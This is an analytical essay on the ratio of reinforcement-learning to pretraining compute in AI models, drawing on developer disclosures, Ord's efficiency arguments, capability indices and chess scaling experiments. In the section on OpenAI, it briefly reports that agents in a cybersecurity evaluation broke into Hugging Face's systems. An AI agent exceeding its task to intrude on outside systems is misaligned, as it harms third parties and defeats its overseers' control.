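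The 85% of Composer 2.5's total compute that went to "additional training" can include next-token prediction, so it does not give an RL-to-pretraining ratio. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* says that Cursor continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on a mixture dominated by code, mostly on sequences of 32,000 tokens and then on longer ones, followed by a short round of SFT before RL. If Composer 2.5 had the same stages and continued pretraining took half of the 85%, RL's share of the total would be 42.5%, and its ratio to all next-token training would be about 0.74. RL exceeds everything else only if the other additional training took less than 35% of the total.

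A high ratio is also easier for Cursor to reach because its base models took less compute to pretrain than frontier models. One of them, Kimi K2.5, has 32 billion active parameters. If Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens (an assumption, but typical of recent open models), pretraining took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Cursor's additional training, at 85% of the total compute, would then be about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The ratio for the same additional training would be 0.33 with a frontier pretraining run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and 0.11 with the 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP that outsiders estimate for Grok 4.

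A company that starts from an open model also has different incentives, because it gets pretraining for free. It doesn't have to weigh spending on RL against spending on pretraining, except for continued pretraining, which Cursor counts on the other side of the comparison. OpenAI and Google have to pay for both stages. Cursor's models also specialise in coding, where automated tests can provide rewards for a very large number of tasks. A general model has to learn many subjects for which suitable RL tasks may be scarce.

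The Composer figures are good evidence that a company can usefully put more compute into post-training than another developer put into the base model, but weak evidence of how a frontier lab divides its own compute. Cursor says that it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times as much total compute. The split between pretraining and RL for that model, if disclosed, would be better evidence and directly comparable with Grok 4's.

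### Disclosures since spring 2026

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives enough information to calculate pretraining compute. The larger model, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens, for about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or three times as much as V3. The paper describes DeepSeek's methods in detail, but its sections on training give no corresponding figure for RL, so RL compute is hard to calculate.

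As with V3.2, DeepSeek trained specialists with SFT and RL. It then replaced the final round of mixed RL with on-policy distillation, in which more than ten specialists act as teachers for a single student model. The student generates rollouts and learns to match the probabilities that the relevant teacher assigns to each possible next token. Like RL, this involves generating rollouts and training on them, but the finished rollouts aren't scored, so it isn't RL in the usual sense. With a teacher of the same size as the student, each token takes about 10 FLOP per active parameter: 2 for the student to generate it, 2 for the teacher to process it and 6 for the student to learn from it.

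The amount of RL compute used for V4-Pro depends on which of these runs are counted. The student may have had no RL after the specialists were finished. If each of ten specialists had RL worth 1% of pretraining compute, the total would be 10%, plus the compute for distillation. A ratio that counts only the last stage would omit the RL that produced most of the new abilities.

OpenAI has confirmed that it has large RL runs but has said less about their size. In July 2026, agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused some of its training to improve security. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's "largest planned frontier reinforcement learning runs" were still on hold in August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes them as runs for future versions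 of Astra, the flagship model it was about to release, and says the company restarted the large one on August 28. It doesn't give GPU-hours, FLOP or cost.

GPT-6 Astra itself came out in early September. OpenAI said it had built the model on its largest training run so far, with more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The statement, as Axios reports it, doesn't give the length of the run or a split between pretraining and RL. Without the length, the run's total compute can't be calculated from the number of chips. 100,000 GPUs provide 2.4 million GPU-hours in a day, nearly as many as DeepSeek needed to pretrain V3, and about 90 times that in three months.

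OpenAI's plan to run more RL for later versions of a finished model also complicates comparisons between RL and pretraining compute. If several versions share one pretraining run, each version's RL compute can be modest relative to pretraining while the total exceeds it. Kourabi and Patel describe GPT-4o and its successors as such a series.

Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, has been far more specific. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), its report on two open models, puts the cost of RL at $2.6 million for MiMo-V2.6-Pro and $0.9 million for the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash. It also gives the number of active parameters and pretraining tokens, which allow a rough estimate of the ratio of RL to pretraining compute.

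| | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 42 billion | 15 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 30 trillion | 48 trillion |
| Pretraining FLOP, by the 6 × rule | 7.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Pretraining cost at DeepSeek-V3's speed and $2 an hour | about $12 million | about $7 million |
| RL cost, as disclosed | $2.6 million | $0.9 million |
| Estimated ratio, in dollars | about 0.2 | about 0.13 |

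The fourth row is the least reliable because Xiaomi may have used different chips at a different price. With utilisation from 15% to 35% and prices from $1.50 to $3 an hour, the ratio could be between 0.06 and 0.29 for Pro and between 0.04 and 0.18 for Flash. The estimate also leaves out mid-training, Xiaomi's name for a stage of continued pretraining on agent-related data. Even so, the estimated ratio is well below 1 for both models.

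Each of Xiaomi's RL steps uses 1,568 tasks with 16 rollouts per task, or about 25,000 rollouts and 2.7–3.7 billion tokens. At 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, one step for Pro takes about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, so six steps take about as much compute as all of R1-Zero's RL. But pretraining has grown as well, and Xiaomi would need about 700 steps of this size for RL to reach a tenth of Pro's pretraining FLOP.

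The report also divides Pro's RL cost into 43.8% for generating rollouts, 43.5% for training and 12.7% for grading. Generation and training cost about the same, whereas *Olmo 3* estimated a ratio of five to one. Xiaomi attributes its efficiency partly to large batches, which keep the chips busy during generation, and to pausing unfinished rollouts, as DeepSeek does. The tasks probably help too, because much of an agent's rollout is tool output. If other developers have made similar progress, RL's penalty in GPU-hours is smaller in 2026 than when critics examined Grok 4.

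Grading took 12.7% of the $2.6 million for Pro, or about $330,000, which is more than DeepSeek's total for R1. Xiaomi's grader is a model that compares the rollouts in a group and rewards the better solutions among those that pass the tests. An estimate based only on rollout tokens would miss this compute.

The following table collects the developers' own statements, leaving out R1.

| Date | Developer and model | What the developer stated | Unit | What the statement leaves out |
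|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Anthropic, no specific model | $1M instead of $0.1M is enough for large gains | Dollars | Which models it refers to |
| Spring 2025 | OpenAI, o3 | Ten times the compute of o1 | None | The absolute amount, and what kind of compute |
| Spring 2025 | Nvidia, Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 H100-hours | GPU-hours | The RL behind the R1 data it used |
| July 2025 | xAI, Grok 4 | Ten times Grok 3's RL, and apparent parity with pretraining | Unclear | The absolute amount |
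| Late 2025 | DeepSeek, V3.2 | More than 10% of pretraining | "Cost" | Whether this is RL or all post-training |
| February 2026 | Cursor, Composer 1.5 | Post-training above pretraining | None | The base model, and RL's part of post-training |
| May 2026 | Cursor, Composer 2.5 | 85% in additional training and RL | None | The split between the two |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | More than 100,000 GPUs | Number of chips | The duration, and RL's part |
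| October 2026 | Xiaomi, MiMo-V2.6 | $2.6M for Pro and $0.9M for Flash | Dollars | Mid-training and earlier experiments |

The table omits Claude, Gemini 4, Kimi K3 and GLM-5, though their developers may have published something about their RL compute. Of the developers in the table, only OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek and Xiaomi pretrained the base models themselves. OpenAI's statements give no ratio of RL to pretraining compute. Disclosures from the other three suggest ratios from about a tenth to parity, and xAI's claim of parity is the least well documented.

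### Final runs and research compute

Most of these figures describe the training of a released model, but developers use far more compute on research. In their study of AI companies' spending, Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of research and development compute at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. A final run includes the pretraining and post-training of a released model. The rest of the compute went to experiments, synthetic data, and models that the companies never released. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies that disclosed their compute spending when they went public in January 2026.

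The analysis compares total spending, taken from MiniMax's and Z.ai's listing documents, with the estimated cost of the models each company released. Total spending over the periods examined was $141 million at MiniMax and $216 million at Z.ai. The spending and release periods are offset by a quarter to allow for the delay between training and release. For OpenAI, the analysis uses an earlier Epoch AI estimate that final runs accounted for about $500 million of $5 billion in spending in 2024.

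The exact percentages are uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, which is a lower bound because they could not remove research spending on Hailuo from the total. The figures in Z.ai's listing documents include payments to outside compute providers but not research on its own hardware, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%. All three estimates measure spending. Final runs probably make up a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

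The broad finding holds despite these problems, and it matters for RL because none of the ratios above includes failed or preliminary runs. If a developer with OpenAI's proportions spends $100 on research and development compute, about $10 goes to final runs. If the ratio of RL to pretraining in those runs is 0.1, RL takes $0.90 and pretraining $9.10. If a fifth of the remaining $90 goes to RL experiments, RL takes $18.90 in total, about twice the cost of the final pretraining run, even though the published ratio would be 0.1.

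The fifth is only an illustration, because Denain and Wu's figures do not separate RL experiments from other research, and a fair comparison would also have to add pretraining experiments to the pretraining total. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that RL experiments could use far more compute than the main RL run, though it expected the gap to narrow as the methods matured. Even Khatri and colleagues, whose project was designed to make RL predictable, used at least three quarters of their compute on runs other than the longest one.

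OpenAI's 9.6% also comes from 2024, when the company had just released its first reasoning models, and the data for the two Chinese companies end in 2025. If RL has since taken up a larger share of the research budget, as Kourabi and Patel believe, the ratios for released models may understate the share of a developer's hardware used for RL. Specialist models also make it harder to separate final training from research. DeepSeek needed its specialists to build V3.2 and V4, but users received only the final models, so the specialists' RL could be counted as either.

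## What additional RL compute buys

The cost of scaling up RL depends on how large the RL stage already is. If the RL-to-pretraining ratio is r, ten times as much RL multiplies the compute of the whole training run by

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

| Ratio at the start | Total compute (pretraining = 1) | Total with ten times the RL | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
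| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 4 | 3.1 times |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |

A developer whose RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining can scale RL tenfold and increase total training compute by only about 9%. If RL already uses as much compute as pretraining, the same tenfold increase raises the total to 5.5 times its previous level. Developers pay for GPU-hours, and the ratio of RL to pretraining is usually higher in GPU-hours than in FLOP, so scaling RL becomes expensive sooner than one would expect from FLOP counts.

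Developers also spend money on research, so their total budget can grow by a smaller percentage than the final run. If the final run takes a tenth of a developer's budget, roughly what Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024, making it 5.5 times larger raises the whole budget by 45%, provided that spending on experiments doesn't grow too.

### Epoch AI's forecast of a slowdown

OpenAI had raised RL compute tenfold between o1 and o3 in about four months, while the total compute of the largest training runs was growing only about fourfold a year. RL compute is part of that total, so it could not keep growing faster than the total for long. In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast that RL compute would catch up with the frontier of total training compute, perhaps within a year, and then grow at the same fourfold rate. Progress in reasoning models might also slow at that point, according to the forecast.

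The date when RL compute would catch up with the frontier depended on the starting point. Epoch AI started its illustration near DeepSeek-R1, whose RL it put at 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and assumed tenfold growth every three to five months. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, it gains three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year while the frontier gains 0.6, so the gap shrinks by 2.4 a year. A frontier of 10²⁶ FLOP is 2.2 orders of magnitude above 6 × 10²³, so catching up takes 11 months. Based on DeepSeek's actual settings, however, R1-Zero's RL took about a hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate. Starting from that lower figure, catching up takes 21 months, which moves the date from spring 2026 to early 2027.

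R1 turned out to be unrepresentative of the leading developers, though. Two months after the forecast, xAI claimed parity between RL and pretraining compute for Grok 4. Even if the ratio in FLOP was only 0.2–0.5, RL would match pretraining before another tenfold increase. DeepSeek and Xiaomi have since reported or implied much lower ratios. The forecast's logic holds up well, but developers reach the limit at different times. It is hard to check whether growth then falls to fourfold a year, because xAI has not published a comparable figure for a later model.

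Epoch AI also gave reasons why progress could be slower or faster than it forecast. Developers might run out of suitable problems before they ran out of compute, and it was unclear how far training on mathematics and code would help with other tasks. But better data and algorithms might have produced most of the gains so far, in which case progress could continue after compute growth slowed.

### Information per rollout

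Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, has argued on theoretical grounds that RL is also an inefficient way to use compute. His essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, counts the bits a model can learn from. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

In pretraining, every token provides some information. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a partly trained model can already guess much of what comes next. Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of pretraining. As a rough check, he assumes that GPT-4 has 10¹² parameters, which could store about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and was trained on 10¹³ tokens. Dividing the storage by the number of tokens also gives about 3 bits per token.

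In RL with a pass-or-fail score, the information comes once per rollout. If the model passes with probability p, the average information in the result is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A pass/fail score provides at most 1 bit of information when the model passes half the time, 0.81 bits when it passes a quarter of the time, and 0.08 bits when it passes 1% or 99% of the time. A rollout of 10,000 tokens therefore yields at most 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than pretraining. An agent that writes a million tokens before it is scored yields 3 million times less per token than pretraining.

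DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason well even though, by the same calculation, its RL training provided far less information per GPU-hour than pretraining did. Based on DeepSeek's figures, the correctness scores for R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts provided at most 5.3 million bits, which is less than a megabyte. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining provided about 44 trillion bits, assuming 3 bits per token. Per GPU-hour, that is at most about 50 bits for RL and about 17 million for pretraining, a factor of roughly 300,000.

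Ord acknowledges that his numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a model may learn less in either pretraining or RL. Developers can also give partial credit, although he doubts that a finer score would add more than a few useful bits. Most importantly, some bits are more useful than others. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded nearly always helps with the task, while knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment helps very little.

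*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, develops this last point into a fuller reply. It argues that RL trains directly on success at the task, whereas pretraining trains on predicting every token. Success at any particular task is incidental to that objective, so most of pretraining's bits are noise for that task.

The essay's best evidence is a comparison with SFT on a model's own successful rollouts. This method uses the same kind of text as RL and gets a training signal from every token, so by a simple count of bits it should work far better than RL, but according to the essay it works less well. The essay also says RL can produce visible gains in as few as ten steps, which would be practically impossible in pretraining. However, the essay reports no experiments of its own, and a few steps can involve a lot of compute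 (one of Xiaomi's steps takes about 25,000 rollouts).

On this account, the shortage of bits still limits RL, which can make a small, precise change to a strong model but could not teach a model language from scratch. RL also has almost nothing to reinforce when a model almost never solves a task. Continued pretraining on similar tasks helps with both problems because it raises the pass rate and leaves RL less to change. The value of additional RL compute therefore depends on what the base model can already do.

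Ord drew a different conclusion from the success of RL, suggesting that having few bits would limit the breadth of what models learn. DeepMind's game-playing systems of the 2010s learned single games to a superhuman level, but training on one Atari game usually interfered with learning another. Pretraining on internet text, by contrast, improves a model at thousands of things its developers never had in mind. If he is right, scores in the areas that developers train on will keep rising but will become a weaker guide to how models perform elsewhere.

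### RL compute against inference compute

Ord's empirical argument in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) comes from charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning models. He uses them to compare two ways of raising a model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition: using more compute for RL during training, or using more at inference so that the finished model can write more tokens before it answers.

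Both panels of the o1 chart cover about a hundredfold increase in compute on a logarithmic axis, and the points in each lie close to a straight line. More inference compute raised o1's score from roughly 20% to 80%, while more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. On the chart from the o3 launch, which uses a different version of AIME, the score rises from about 26% to 88% over a ten-thousandfold increase in RL compute. The last column of the table below shows how much more compute a rise from 20% to 80% would take at each slope.

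| Chart | Gain in points | Increase in compute | Points per tenfold increase | Increase needed for 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, inference | 60 | 100 times | 30 | 100 times |
| o1, RL | 33 | 100 times | 16.5 | about 4,300 times |
| o1 and o3, RL | 62 | 10,000 times | 15.5 | about 7,400 times |

Ord rounds the RL slope to half the inference slope, so RL compute must grow by twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain. For example, 10,000 times more RL compute matches 100 times more inference compute, and ten times more RL compute matches about three times more inference compute.

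Ord found that pattern in other OpenAI charts. o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, and o3 needed about three times as many as GPT-5 on two other benchmarks. The comparison with GPT-5 is weak support, because OpenAI has not said that GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL compute, and Ord only inferred that a tenfold increase would fit the pattern.

Ord's comparison with pretraining is even less secure. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Ord cites two estimates, one from research on board games, that matching such a step would take about 1,000 times more inference compute. Squaring 1,000 gives a million times more RL compute for one GPT-sized step. This result is sensitive to small errors, and using the o1 chart's measured slope of 16.5 instead of 15 reduces the million to about 285,000.

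More RL can be worth buying even at a poor exchange rate, because the developer pays for training once but pays for inference every time someone uses the model. Suppose pretraining costs 1, RL costs r, and serving the model over its lifetime costs D. Ten times as much RL costs an extra 9r, and getting the same score from three times as many tokens costs an extra 2D, so RL is cheaper when 9r is less than 2D. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, serving only has to cost more than 4.5% of pretraining for RL to be cheaper. If RL costs as much as pretraining, serving has to cost more than 4.5 times pretraining. Ord notes that frontier developers already spend more on deploying their models than on training them, so even the second condition may hold for a very popular model.

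Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, probably a reasoning model built on it, and found that RL raised the score only modestly at a fixed number of tokens. RL also let the model make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, which raised the score much further. He concluded that most of RL's benefit requires spending more each time the model is used. In November 2025, he expected 10 or 100 times more RL to bring one or two more jumps beyond GPT-5, after which scaling RL would no longer be cheap.

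### How reliable the exchange rate is

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that more inference is often the more efficient choice for tasks that a model can already solve with enough thinking. But RL makes some tasks possible that the earlier model could not do with any amount of inference compute, so those tasks have no exchange rate between RL and inference compute.

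Epoch AI also thinks the evidence for the 10,000 figure is thin, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes and the slopes rest on few data points. The objection about the axes is only partly right, because Ord found a version of the o1 chart with relative numbers that confirm the hundredfold range. The absolute amounts are still missing, and both RL curves come from one company's models on one competition.

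A more serious problem is that the slope can change. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient when it was a small part of the training cost, and Epoch AI expects that algorithms, tasks and environments have improved considerably since o1 and o3. In one comparison it cites, a newer RL recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, although at a much smaller scale than o1. If OpenAI doubled its RL slope to equal an unchanged inference slope, matching 100 times more inference would take 100 times more RL instead of 10,000 times more.

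Since o3, developers have also put much of their effort into RL for new domains beyond mathematics and coding. A plot of AIME scores against a company's total RL compute would therefore show poor returns, even if the extra compute had taught the model to use a browser or edit spreadsheets.

Falling prices weaken Ord's point about the cost of each use, although the newest capabilities are still expensive when they first appear. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell by a factor of about three. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given capability generally falls five- to tenfold per year, but warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the small models responsible for much of that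 decline.

The information argument alone cannot explain why the RL slope is shallow. If RL always needed 10,000 times more compute than pretraining to learn the same thing, its curve on a logarithmic axis would be further to the right but have the same slope. The slope would be shallower only if RL became less efficient as training went on.

Longer rollouts could have that effect. In DeepSeek's chart for R1-Zero, the average response grew roughly in a straight line, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If length is proportional to the number of steps so far, then

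compute used after s steps ∝ 1 + 2 + … + s ≈ s² / 2

and the number of steps grows only with the square root of compute. A hundredfold increase in compute buys ten times as many steps. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, this halves the slope against compute.

The halving matches the difference in slope that Ord found in the o1 chart, but the match could be a coincidence. OpenAI has not published the length of o1's rollouts during training, and the chart compares RL training with inference, whose slope has its own causes. Ord estimates that RL needs three times as many orders of magnitude of compute as pretraining for the same gain, and growing length accounts for only a factor of two. A developer can also limit the length or choose tasks that need less thinking. The curve could also flatten because a model that passes nearly every training task gets little information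 from each rollout, or because a model that trains too long on the same tasks learns less that carries over to new ones. Harder and more varied tasks would reduce both problems, so part of the poor return on compute may be due to a shortage of good tasks.

### The forecasts and the Epoch Capabilities Index

If RL had driven recent progress and then run into its compute limit, progress should have slowed by 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Non-reasoning models had gained 6 points a year. These are some of the record scores.

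| Release | Model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |

The record rose with no visible slowdown up to June 2026. It gained 12.6 points a year from o1 to GPT-5.2 Pro, and 15 points a year from GPT-5.2 Pro to Claude Fable 5. No model in the data set a new record in the twelve weeks from then to September, and including those weeks lowers the 2026 rate to about 10 points a year. Twelve weeks is too short to mean much, since the record also stood for fifteen weeks after o1. Small changes in the rate are not meaningful either, because the 90% intervals on recent scores span about six points.

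The steady rise counts against the idea that progress would slow once RL compute could no longer grow tenfold every few months. It counts less against Epoch AI's forecast about compute, which could be right even if progress continued for other reasons. The score rose by 4.4 points between o1 and o3, along with a tenfold increase in RL compute. If every tenfold increase added 4.4 points, three a year would add about 13 points, close to the observed trend, but fourfold growth a year would add only 2.6. So either RL compute kept growing faster than forecast, each increase raised the score more, or most of the gain came from something else. We can't tell which from the index, because it plots scores against time and has no data on RL compute.

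Ord's claims are even harder to test this way, because he expected progress to rely increasingly on longer thinking and the index does not hold the number of tokens fixed. For example, Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B in July 2025, "Thinking", which scores 144.8, and "Instruct", which scores 139.0. The difference of nearly 6 points is larger than the gain from o1 to o3, although the two versions' training also differed.

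In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI acknowledges that developers scaled inference compute, used more RL and introduced reasoning tokens within the same few months. The date of the acceleration is also uncertain. Another Epoch AI analysis places it in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

Outside observers disagree about the main cause of AI progress. Kourabi and Patel attribute major gains to the growth of RL compute. *The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that progress has come from more and better data, including large amounts of work by paid human experts, and treats RL mainly as a way to turn compute into more data. These explanations overlap, since rollouts that pass a test are themselves training data. Developers' accounts don't separate the causes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to investments in pretraining,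 RL and alignment together.

Whether the line is straight also depends on how the index was built. A different statistical model of the same benchmark results could produce a curve. *General capability*, a forum post on measuring AI progress, compares the index to IQ, where equal steps in score need not be equal steps in ability.

Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers. A fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent RL training has not focused on such restricted conditions. This fits Ord's hypothesis about breadth, but WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in its trend would be hard to detect.

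Comparing models that share a pretraining run removes at least one confounding factor. DeepSeek-V3, R1 and V3.2 all build on V3's original pretraining, and they score 133.1, 139.7 and 146.5 respectively on Epoch AI's index. The total gain of 13 points is nearly what the frontier gains in a year. Given DeepSeek's reported budgets, this is good evidence that a modest amount of post-training can produce a large improvement. It doesn't isolate the effect of RL compute, because V3.2 also had continued pretraining and better methods.

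xAI's models offer a comparison closer to parity. By the company's account, only RL compute grew between Grok 3 and Grok 4, and the score rose from 139.1 to 146.9. The gain is larger than the one from o1 to o3, which is not what one would expect if returns to RL were already collapsing. But if the claim of parity is right, xAI needed about 1.8 times Grok 3's total compute to get it, and the result was no better than o3.

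## How to divide compute between pretraining and RL

A developer with a fixed amount of compute for one model should divide it between pretraining and RL so that one more unit would raise the model's score equally in either stage. At any other split, moving compute from the stage where it adds less to the stage where it adds more would raise the score.

A simple model shows what this implies. Let P be pretraining compute and R be RL compute, and suppose that

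score = a log₁₀ P + b log₁₀ R + constant

Each tenfold increase in pretraining then adds a points, and each tenfold increase in RL adds b points. One more unit of compute adds an amount proportional to a / P in pretraining and b / R in RL. The two are equal when

RL share = R / (P + R) = b / (a + b)

By Ord's estimate of RL's returns relative to pretraining, b is a third of a, which makes the best RL share 25%. Suppose a is 30 points, b is 10, and a developer splits 100 units of compute into 90 for pretraining and 10 for RL. The next unit would then raise the score three times as much in RL as in pretraining. Moving to the best split, 75 and 25, would raise the score by 1.6 points, and an even split would score 2.3 points below the best. A developer can therefore be far from the best share and lose only a little.

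The formula applies to whichever resource is scarce. If that is GPU-hours, RL should get 25% of them. If RL's utilisation is a third of pretraining's, those GPU-hours provide only 10% of the total FLOP.

This model wrongly treats the two stages as independent, because the gain from RL depends heavily on the base model.

### Why RL needs a strong base model

A group of rollouts that all fail gives RL nothing to reinforce. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of 16 contains at least one success is

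1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

This is 1.6% when p is 0.1%, 15% when p is 1%, and 56% when p is 5%. Pretraining that raises the success rate from 0.1% to 5% makes about 35 times as many groups useful, for the same number of rollouts.

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested this dependence by training more than 100 models, with 1 or 4 billion parameters, through every stage from pretraining to RL. When they skipped continued pretraining on mathematics, a model could be worse at mathematics after RL than after SFT alone, for instance when they scored the most common of its 16 answers. RL tended to help more as they added mathematical text, and accuracy levelled off after about 32 billion tokens.

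General pretraining had diminishing returns too. For the 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy after SFT (again using the most common answer) rose from 8% with 20 billion tokens to 15% with 80 billion, but only to 17% with 320 billion. RL added roughly the same amount at each level of pretraining, and pretraining beyond 80 billion tokens raised the final accuracy only slightly.

A larger model also didn't help until it was pretrained on enough text. With equal pretraining compute, the small model trained on 320 billion tokens scored 20.1% after RL, and the large one trained on 80 billion scored 15.7%. When both were trained on 160 billion tokens, the large model scored 27.8% and the small one 17.5%.

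*IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), a study of how to allocate compute for rollouts, concludes that the gain from RL depends on total compute and on how the base model interacts with the set of training problems. The same RL budget can be too large for one combination of model and problems and too small for another.

### Chess models trained from scratch

In the most direct study of the split, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (July 2026), Shen, Li and colleagues trained models to play chess. With chess, they could control all of the pretraining data and check every move, and the models were small enough to train many times. The models went through the same training stages as a language model. DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned chess through self-play, without pretraining on human games, but Shen and colleagues consider RL without pretraining impractical for language models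 because there are too many possible outputs.

In pretraining, the models learned to predict the next token in human games from the website Lichess. Each move took four tokens: the piece, where it started, where it went, and a marker for special cases such as check. The vocabulary had 81 tokens, compared with about 100,000 in a typical language model. The researchers pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on 200 million to 52 billion tokens.

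SFT then trained the models to reason in chess moves. For each of 33,000 puzzles, a pretrained model generated several continuations. The researchers listed these one after another as a reasoning trace, then gave the best one as the answer.

For RL, they used about 62,000 puzzles and GRPO with eight rollouts per puzzle. A rollout earned 1 if the model found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise. They ran RL on models of four sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters), with 8 to 11 levels of pretraining compute at each size, for a total of 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. They counted RL compute as 10 FLOP per parameter per token, which includes running a reference copy of the model.

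Within each run, the score rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of RL compute:

score = S + B (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

Here C is RL compute, C₀ is a reference amount (10²⁰ FLOP), S is the score at C₀, and B is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in C. The score is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, on puzzles of intermediate difficulty.

Models with more pretraining scored higher after a given amount of RL and also improved faster. S depended closely on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts moves in games it has not seen. The rank correlation between lower loss and a higher score after RL rose from 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL to 0.99 at 10²⁰. The slope B rose with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, with a correlation of 0.84, and slightly with model size.

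Pretraining also limited how much RL could raise scores. Only the 20-million-parameter models trained long enough for their scores to level off. Their estimated ceilings (the scores they would approach with unlimited RL) ranged from 12% to 47%, and models with lower pretraining loss had higher ceilings.

At each level of total compute, the researchers identified the split between pretraining and RL that achieved the highest score. For the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share in the best split rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. When total compute was small, RL on a weak model achieved little, so more pretraining was the better use of compute. When it was larger, extra pretraining brought diminishing gains, so a larger share for RL worked better.

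The researchers then combined their law with a formula that predicts pretraining loss from model size and tokens. This let them score hundreds of possible splits without training the models. The best RL share rose from about 20% for the 50-million-parameter model to about 28% for the 680-million-parameter model, or RL-to-pretraining ratios of 0.25 and 0.39. As in the simple model above, the score changed little near the best split.

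These shares hold only for pass@1. When the researchers gave each model 16 attempts and counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded, more RL barely helped the larger models, and extra pretraining often helped more. This fits their finding that RL sometimes strengthened wrong moves as well as right ones. A developer that samples many answers and picks the best would want a lower RL share.

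The shares also measure compute in FLOP rather than GPU-hours. For the 50-million-parameter model, 2,000 RL steps took about 160 hours on Nvidia's H200 chip. Even if every rollout had reached its maximum length, the run would have used only about 1% of the chip's peak computing capacity. Shen and colleagues chose FLOP to separate the effect of the algorithm from the efficiency of the machines, but a developer paying for GPU-hours could reach a different split.

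### Tests of the chess law

Shen and colleagues tested the law by leaving out one run at a time and predicting it from the other 35. The typical error was 1.9 percentage points, or 1.0 if they used the model's actual pretraining loss instead of a predicted one. The law was much better at predicting a model's general level than the shape of its RL curve. When it had to predict the loss as well, it fit the median run worse than a flat line at that run's average. They point out that some of the curves were almost flat, which makes this a harsh test.

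A harder test left out all the runs of one model size. The error was 1.3–1.7 points for the three smaller sizes but 4.8 points for the 680-million-parameter model, which is only 3.4 times as large as the next largest.

They also checked the pattern on mathematics, with a language model of about 1 billion parameters. They pretrained it on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from mathematical web pages, and saved 14 versions along the way, starting at 10 billion tokens. They then gave each version the same SFT and up to 3,000 steps of RL on about 25,000 problems. Lower pretraining loss again predicted a higher score after RL, and versions with more pretraining improved faster.

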